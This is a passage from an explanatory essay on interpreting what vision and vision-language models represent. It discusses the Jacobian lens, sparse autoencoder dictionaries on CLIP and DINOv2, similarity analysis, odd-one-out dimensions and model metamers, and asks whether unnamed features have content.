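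Samples don't remove the need for names, though. If we point at a blade and say "that shade", the word "shade" makes it clear that we don't mean the blade's length or sharpness. If we show somebody three photographs that activate a unit and say "it represents that", we haven't said whether we mean the grip, the lighting or the threat. Pointing lets us specify finer values of a property we already know how to pick out, but it doesn't by itself reveal a property we have missed.

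### What a language model can put into words

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a model's reports draw on a small part of its activations, so a researcher who asks a vision-language model what information it uses may get an incomplete answer. The main experiments used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The team developed a method called the Jacobian lens, which finds a direction in each layer for every token in the model's vocabulary. For layer ℓ, it computes

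$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The fraction measures how a small change to the activation at position t would affect the model's last layer at that position or a later one, t′. E is the average over positions and 1,000 pieces of text. Multiplying this average by the matrix that turns the last layer into word scores gives the directions. Moving an activation along the "spider" direction makes the model more likely, on average, to say "spider" at some point. The team uses "J-space component" to mean the part of an activation that can be built by combining a few of these directions.

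To test the role of the J-space, Gurnee and colleagues recorded the model's activation when asked about a concept, subtracted the average for other concepts, and split the result into a J-space component and a remainder. The J-space component held only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance. They then asked the model to think of, for example, a sport and name it, and swapped one sport for another along each component, with changes of equal size. The new sport appeared among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials when they swapped the J-space component, and in 5 per cent when they swapped the remainder.

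Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) says that the J-space holds a few dozen concepts at a time and makes up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. That fraction is a share of variance, so it doesn't show that the model can't describe nine tenths of what it represents. In the sport experiment, both components came from the same nameable concept, and much of the difference between them was in format. Whether information is in a form the model can report also depends on the task. When the model continued a passage with lines of a fixed width, it broke its own line in about the right place, but number words were practically absent from the lens. Number words did appear when the researchers asked how long the line was.

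Another experiment shows more clearly why a description can be incomplete. The model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced the "Spanish" direction with "French". The model then said that the passage was in French, and named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. A researcher who relied on free description would have been wrong about what guided the writing.

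The lens is also limited by its vocabulary, because in its basic form it can name only concepts that have a single token. For example, "prompt injection", a type of attack hidden in a text, shows up as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to put them together. Swapping small numbers often failed to change the answer, and Gurnee and colleagues can't tell whether the model handles those numbers outside the J-space or represents them along directions that don't match the number words. Neither would show that the model fails to represent the numbers.

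It isn't clear how far these findings extend to images, because the experiments described here used text. In one example from the paper, the lens shows the model recognising a picture of a face. This suggests that some visual content reaches the J-space, but one readout can't show how much stays outside it. The method needs a model that produces words, so it doesn't apply to an image encoder on its own. The team predicts that models that can generate images might develop a visual part of this workspace that is less tied to vocabulary.

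A visual version of the Spanish experiment would help. A researcher could show a model the lunging man, replace the "threatening" direction with the "friendly" one, and ask the model to describe the man's manner and write the next line of a story set in that kitchen. If the model described the man as friendly but had the other characters run for the door, it would still be using the threat in a form that its description did not reflect.

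## Finding contents without a list of names

Researchers can also start from the distinctions a network already makes between images and name them later, or not at all. This may reveal ways of grouping scenes that nobody thought to list. The results still depend on how many groups the researcher chooses to look for and which photographs they use.

### Rewriting an activation as a sum of a few items

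A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained without labels to express each activation as a sum of a few directions in activation space, drawn from a large dictionary that it also learns. The aim is to separate properties that share the same units.

Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, describe an encoding step and a decoding step. For an activation v,

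$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}^\top (v-b)\big), \qquad \hat v = W_{\text{dec}}^\top z + b$$

Each number in the vector z gives one item's strength in this activation. The function σ sets most of those numbers to zero. The decoder multiplies each item's direction by its strength and adds the results. The vector b is a learned constant. Training minimises the squared error between v and v̂. To keep z sparse, the researcher either adds a penalty on its total size or keeps only the K largest strengths.

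Suppose training on the toy layer has produced four items, b is zero, and the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder. The strengths before σ are then:

| Item | Direction | Man with knife, (2, 1, 3) | Man with spoon, (2, 1, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0, 0) | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| B | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| C | (0, 0.8, −0.6) | −1.0 | 0.5 |
| D | (0, 0.96, 0.28) | 1.8 | 1.1 |

With K = 2, only B and A stay active for the knife photograph, and the decoder returns 3B + 2A = (2, 1.8, 2.4), which is roughly the original (2, 1, 3). For the spoon photograph, A and D stay active, and the decoder returns about (2, 1.06, 0.31). Item B is therefore active for the knife and inactive for the spoon, even though nobody has used the word "knife".

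With K = 1, the knife photograph would keep only item B, and the spoon photograph would keep only item A. Item A would then seem to respond to the spoon and not the knife, although both photographs have the same value along A's direction. So the researcher's choice of K partly determines what an item appears to detect.

### Reconstruction and focus on CLIP

Pach and colleagues trained dictionaries on a large CLIP image encoder, using the vector that represents the whole image and photographs from ImageNet. They measured reconstruction by R², the share of the variation in the activations that the decoder recovers. They also scored how focused each item is, by how similar the images that activate it are to one another:

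$$\text{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n\neq m} a_n a_m s_{nm}}{\sum_{n\neq m} a_n a_m}$$

Here a<sub>n</sub> is the item's activation on image n, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and s<sub>nm</sub> is the similarity of images n and m according to DINOv2, an encoder trained without labels. (The paper's printed formula divides by the number of pairs instead, but it reports scores of 1.00, which that version could not reach.)

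These are the results for different values of K on the encoder's last layer:

| Items allowed per image (K) | R² | Average focus score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.3% | 0.37 |
| 10 | 60.6% | 0.19 |
| 20 | 66.8% | 0.16 |
| 50 | 74.9% | 0.07 |

According to the caption, the dictionary is 16 times the size of the layer, but the K = 20 row matches the paper's other results for a dictionary of 768 items, the same size as the layer. A larger dictionary improves reconstruction, and with K = 20 and 64 times as many items, R² rose to 78.2 per cent. The average focus score rose to 0.23 with four times as many items, then fell to 0.13 at the largest size.

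The best items in the largest dictionaries scored 1.00, while the best ordinary unit in the layer scored 0.01. This contrast exaggerates the difference, because an ordinary unit is rarely at its minimum and so nearly every image has some weight in its score. Suppose an ordinary unit has an activation of 1 on ten pictures of parrots and 0.5 on 990 other pictures. The pairs of parrots contribute only 0.035 per cent of the weight, so the score is close to the average similarity of all the pictures. A dictionary item that responds to the same ten parrots and is zero elsewhere gets a high score. The ordinary units in the last layer averaged 0.0135 with a standard deviation of 0.0002, which suggests that the score hardly distinguishes between them. Comparing only the top sixteen images for each unit would be fairer.

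Pach and colleagues checked the score against human judgement. Seventy-one people compared 1,000 pairs of image sets, each set showing the sixteen images that most activated one unit, and said which set looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". They agreed with the score 79 per cent of the time, but only 56 per cent when the two sets' scores were nearly equal. The question was about focus, so the answers don't show what share of the units people could name. Sixteen images can look alike for a reason nobody can put into words, or for so many reasons that different people would give the set different names.

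The reconstruction figures also limit what we can conclude from a missing item. If a dictionary recovers 78 per cent of the variation and has no item for threat, threat may be in the remaining 22 per cent. It may also be spread over several items, or be too rare in the training images to have its own. ImageNet has over a hundred breeds of dog and no category for fights, so a dictionary trained on it is far more likely to separate terriers from poodles than lunging men from cooks.

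### When a second run finds different items

If the items belong to the network, retraining the dictionary on the same activations should produce roughly the same items. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) tested this on DINOv2 by changing only the random seed. They matched each item in one dictionary with an item in the other to maximize the pairs' average cosine similarity. The average was 0.54 for a standard dictionary of 2,000 items that keeps the K largest strengths.

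Fel and colleagues suggest that an average similarity near 0.5 means roughly that half the items reappear and the other half are new. But the average would also be 0.5 if every item had moved by 60 degrees, in which case none would have reappeared. The distribution of the similarities would show which is closer to the truth. Either way, a researcher who lists what DINOv2 represents from one such run could expect a colleague's list to look rather different.

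One way to make the items more consistent between runs is to require each to be close to a weighted average of real activations. Reducing the data to 32,000 cluster centres first makes this practical. With this requirement, the average similarity between runs rose to 0.93, and R² hardly changed (89.3 per cent, compared with 89.5). Older methods of decomposing data were about as stable, but their R² was only 55 to 67 per cent.

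Some of that stability may come from the starting point. In the published pseudocode, each dictionary begins as a copy of cluster centres, so runs that share a set of centres begin with the same dictionary. Even a perfectly stable method can produce the same wrong result on every run.

A test with a known answer is therefore more informative. Fel and colleagues made collages of four objects, drawn from sets of 9 to 20, and checked whether each object had its own dictionary item. On DINOv2, the standard dictionary averaged 81 per cent accuracy and the constrained versions 94 to 95 per cent. Always answering that an object is absent would be right 56 per cent of the time with 9 objects and 80 per cent with 20, so the improvement is larger than it looks. However, the team set the number of items to the number of objects, and nobody knows the equivalent number for photographs of real scenes such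 as kitchens.

### Items that nobody would have listed

The constrained dictionaries produced some unexpected items. One was active on barbers but not on their clients, and another was active on the shadows of dogs. People listing social features might include "caring" or "touching", but few would think to include the barber's role in a haircut. The first item may still depend on something simpler, such as standing up or holding scissors, and photographs of seated barbers would help test this.

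In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a dictionary of 32,000 items on DINOv2. It used eight items for each patch vector and recovered more than 88 per cent of the variation. They then attached linear readouts for naming the object, outlining it and estimating depth, and identified which items each readout relied on.

Some of the most important items for naming an object were what the team calls "Elsewhere" items. For pictures of rabbits, such an item is active on the grass and the sky but not on the rabbit. This activity disappeared when the researchers removed the rabbit, so it depends on the rabbit, even though a map of where the item is active would suggest that it detects background. Its content may therefore be "there is a rabbit in this picture, but not here". On that reading, the item would be in error if it were active on an empty field.

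Fel and colleagues describe this as a learned negation. A more modest description is that patches exchange information through self-attention, so the representation of a grass patch can include the information that a rabbit is nearby. The researchers also trained the readout that used the item. The result therefore shows that a classifier attached to DINOv2 can use the item, but doesn't show what DINOv2 itself does with it.

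Other items were active only on the registers, four extra vectors that belong to no patch. These items responded to properties of the whole picture, such as motion blur, lighting or a wide-angle lens. Three items were active on practically every image and showed whether a patch was at the left, right or bottom, which conflicts with the method's assumption that each item is rare. The dictionary also contained pairs of items pointing in nearly opposite directions, such as one for white shirts and one for black shirts. Some people might prefer to count each pair as a single dimension.

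The team thinks these oddities indicate that the method assumes the wrong geometry. They propose that a patch vector is a sum of mixtures. For example, one mixture might place the patch among kinds of animal, a second among colours and a third among positions. In support, they found that mixtures of about ten landmarks per image reconstruct that image's patches as well as the dictionary does. However, they fitted the landmarks to each image separately, while the same dictionary has to work for every image, and they call the evidence preliminary.

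If Fel and colleagues are right, the activations of one layer cannot determine a unique list of contents. For example, adding every point of an equilateral triangle to every point of the same triangle upside down, as vectors, gives a regular hexagon. Adding three suitable line segments gives the same hexagon. So if a layer's activations filled a hexagon, they could come from two properties that each mix three landmarks, or from three properties that each run between two extremes. More photographs would fill in the hexagon more densely without favouring either answer. Fel and colleagues suggest looking at how earlier layers produced the activations, which might distinguish between the two.

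### Checking the items against words and edited pictures

Evaluation usually uses names even when training does not. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) compared items from CLIP and DINOv2 dictionaries with attributes that people had marked in pictures. Since a dictionary may split "striped belly" into an item for stripes and an item for bellies, they let a group of items represent one attribute and counted the group as active if any of its items was.

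They then tested the matches on pairs of synthetic images that differ in one attribute. If a bird's belly changes from plain to striped, the items matched to "striped" should switch on and those matched to "plain" should switch off. Larger dictionaries matched the annotations better but tended to respond less well to the edits, because with more candidates, more will fit the annotations for the wrong reason. They therefore recommend moderate sizes. Of the measures they examined, only their two reliably distinguished trained dictionaries from ones with random weights.

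*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) avoids a fixed list by generating a description for each item. One model captions small squares of each picture. A language model then writes the description from the captions and activations for the squares of five pictures that strongly activate the item. Next, a language model uses the description to predict the activations for squares of ten other pictures, five that strongly activate the item and five chosen at random. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

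The usual measures of a dictionary's quality, including reconstruction, sparsity and the focus score of Pach and colleagues, correlated neither with this score nor with each other. So a dictionary's items can be hard to describe even when it reconstructs activations well and its items respond to similar pictures. But the language models in this procedure are given only captions, so an item for something that captions rarely mention would score badly even if anyone could see what the pictures had in common.

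To find the share of items that people can name, researchers would have to ask several people to name each item independently, then test whether one person's name for an item lets another person predict its activation on new pictures. An average correlation or focus score can't give this share, because a few excellent items could produce the same average as many mediocre ones.

### Comparing distances between images

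Representational similarity analysis does not require a list of items. The researcher computes the distance between every pair of images in a model's activation space, does the same for another model or for people's judgements, and correlates the two lists of distances. For 100 images, each list has 100 × 99 ÷ 2 = 4,950 entries. The two systems can have different numbers of units, because the comparison uses only distances. This method matched a network to a monkey's visual cortex even though the network was relying on planted patches of pixels.

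The measure of distance affects the answer. Suppose a layer with two units produces these activations:

- man lunging with a knife: (4, 4)
- woman swinging a bottle at someone: (4, 2)
- cook slicing onions: (1, 1)

By straight-line distance, the man and the woman are closest, at 2.0 apart, while the man and the cook are 4.2 apart, as though the layer grouped people by threat. By cosine similarity, the man and the cook are identical because their activations point in the same direction, as though the layer grouped people by knives. To choose between the two measures, a researcher needs to know what later layers do with the size of an activation.

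The choice of images also matters. If the set contains only men lunging with knives and cooks holding spoons, a network that groups images by threat would produce the same distances as one that groups them by whether they show a knife.

### Dimensions from odd-one-out choices

One correlation says how well two systems agree but not what they agree about. Researchers can instead work backwards from many odd-one-out choices to a set of dimensions that would explain them. They give each image i a vector x<sub>i</sub> of non-negative numbers and take the similarity of two images to be s<sub>ij</sub> = x<sub>i</sub> · x<sub>j</sub>. The probability that image k is the odd one out is then

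$$P(k) = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{s_{ij}}+e^{s_{ik}}+e^{s_{jk}}}$$

A program adjusts the vectors until the formula predicts the recorded choices, while a penalty keeps most of the numbers in the vectors near zero. People then look at the images with the highest values on each dimension and try to say what the dimension represents.

The requirement that the numbers be non-negative strongly affects which dimensions the program finds. Suppose the first dimension is threat and the second is knives, so the lunging man is (1, 1), the cook is (0, 1) and the woman with the bottle is (1, 0). Rotating all three by 45 degrees gives (1.41, 0), (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). The similarities don't change, so both versions predict the same choices, but the first dimension is now a blend of threat and knives, and the second contrasts them. The program rejects the rotated version only because of the −0.71.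 The researcher supplied the rule that excludes it, though the rule seems reasonable for properties that are either present or absent.

Du and colleagues (2025), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, applied this approach to models' answers. They collected 4.7 million choices about 1,854 objects from a text-only language model and a multimodal one, and derived 66 dimensions for each model. People could interpret the dimensions, and the objects clustered much as they do in people's choices, though the models' dimensions were not identical to people's. The result is limited as evidence about vision because the text-only model also produced human-like dimensions. A multimodal model could therefore produce many similar dimensions by recognising each object and relying on what it had learned from text about that kind of object.

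*Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner et al., 2025) avoided that problem by computing the choices from the activations of an image-recognition network. Some of the resulting dimensions were visual and some semantic, but the visual ones were much more dominant than in people. Many dimensions seemed easy to interpret, but comparing them directly with human dimensions revealed substantial differences. If people label a dimension "animals" after looking at the pictures that score highest on it, they may miss that the network gives high values to anything with fur.

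Even for people, the number of dimensions depends on what the experimenter asks and shows. *Multidimensional Observer Model and Perceptual Dimensions of Human Image Quality Assessment* (Zhao, Lin and Zhu, 2026) models people's choices of which of two images is closer to a reference image. The model needed about ten dimensions to predict these choices as well as it could when the images differed in blur, noise or compression, and roughly ten times as many when they also differed in meaning.

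The question and the pictures both changed, so either could explain the difference. Zhao and colleagues also built their dimensions from the activations of an existing vision network, so they could only find distinctions that the network already made. A statement such as "People perceive images along 66 dimensions" would therefore be a claim about a particular experiment. The same caution applies to counts of a model's dimensions.

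### Pictures that a model cannot tell apart

The methods so far look for differences that a model registers. Metamers reveal differences that it ignores. The term comes from colour science, where two lights are metamers if they differ physically but look the same. For a network, a researcher picks a layer f and a photograph x₀, usually starts from random noise, and changes the pixels to find

$$x' = \arg\min_{x}\,\lVert f(x)-f(x_0)\rVert^2$$

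If the match is exact, everything the network computes from that layer alone will be the same for both images. For example, a network that begins by averaging the red, green and blue values of each pixel can't distinguish an image of a red knife from one of a blue knife if the averages match at every pixel.

Feather and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made metamers for many image and sound networks. People often found metamers from the late layers completely unrecognisable, even though the network treated them as equivalent to, say, a photograph of a dog. Changes to the networks or their training made the metamers easier for people to recognise, but people still recognised them less well than the networks did. Other networks often failed to recognise them too, so each network seems to ignore some differences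 that other networks don't, beyond those the task requires it to ignore.

These 2023 results concern the networks of that time. In 2025, Linsley and colleagues still listed metamers among the aspects of human perception that are hard to model without special measures. By then, more accurate networks had begun to diverge from people in other ways, so there is little reason to expect greater accuracy alone to fix the problem.

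A metamer is an unusually strict counterexample to a claim about content. Suppose a pattern of coloured specks produces the same activation in a layer as the photograph of the lunging man. Any state in that layer that is high for the man is also high for the specks. If the state's content is "this person is threatening", the state badly misrepresents the specks. A defender could reply that the content is something broader that the man and the specks share, but that gives up the claim that the state represents threat.

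Those specks don't show that the network never detects threat. No camera would produce them, and the same state might separate lunging men from cooks in every real photograph. People also misperceive carefully designed images. Metamers would be stronger evidence against threat detection if they were made by changing a real photograph as little as possible, so that the lunging man becomes a cook while the activation stays the same.

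The researcher still chooses the layer, the starting image and how close a match has to be. When the researcher asks people to pick what a metamer shows from a list of categories, the method relies on a list of names again. Asking them which of two metamers looks more like the original photograph would avoid that.

### Whether an unnamed dimension has a content

Suppose nobody can name a certain item in a dictionary, but it predicts which new photographs will lead a vision-language model to warn someone, and turning it down stops the warnings. Something like this is already technically possible. Pach and colleagues attached a dictionary to the CLIP encoder in LLaVA and fixed each of 1,000 items in turn at a high value. Each time, they gave the model a blank white image, asked for a one-word description, and measured how similar the word was to the sixteen images that most activate the item.

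The average similarity was 0.259, compared with 0.212 without the change. Random pairs of images and category names scored 0.185 and correct pairs 0.283, so the change moved the answers from about 28 to 76 per cent of the way between those two values. The test doesn't require naming any item, but it measures similarity with CLIP, which also supplied the encoder. The team also suppressed content by lowering an item for knives on a photograph of a chopping board. The model first described the knives as wooden utensils and then left them out, while still mentioning the board and the strawberries.

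One answer is that the unnamed item already has a content. Harding's conditions on information, use and possible error don't require a name. Experienced chick sexers can sort day-old chicks by sex at a glance, and although some struggle to say what they are looking at, we accept that they detect something about the chicks. On this view, the lack of a name is a gap in the researcher's description. It would be odd if a state in the model acquired a content when somebody thought of a good phrase for it.

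The other answer is that prediction and control identify only the vehicle that carries the content. A mechanic can discover that cutting a wire stops the engine without learning what signal the wire carries. The objection to an unexplained label such as happiness<sub>M</sub> applies here too, because an item that represents whatever activates it can never be wrong. The chick sexers are different because we can catch the sexers' mistakes when the chicks grow up.

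The second answer seems right about what is missing, but something other than a word could supply it. Suppose people learn from examples to sort new pictures, as they might for happiness<sub>M</sub>, and they agree with each other but disagree with the item in a few cases. A researcher could change the item's value in those cases to match the people's answer and see whether the model gives fewer needless warnings. If it does, that is a reason to say the item was wrong, and so to attribute a content that people can recognise but not name.

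As with a named property, people could still learn a different rule from the one the model uses, and the researcher needs some idea of what that other rule might be to choose pictures that separate the two. If no person, instrument or other model can learn to sort the pictures, the item is still useful for predicting and changing the model's behaviour. The researcher should then report it as an item that affects warnings and leave open what it represents about the scene.
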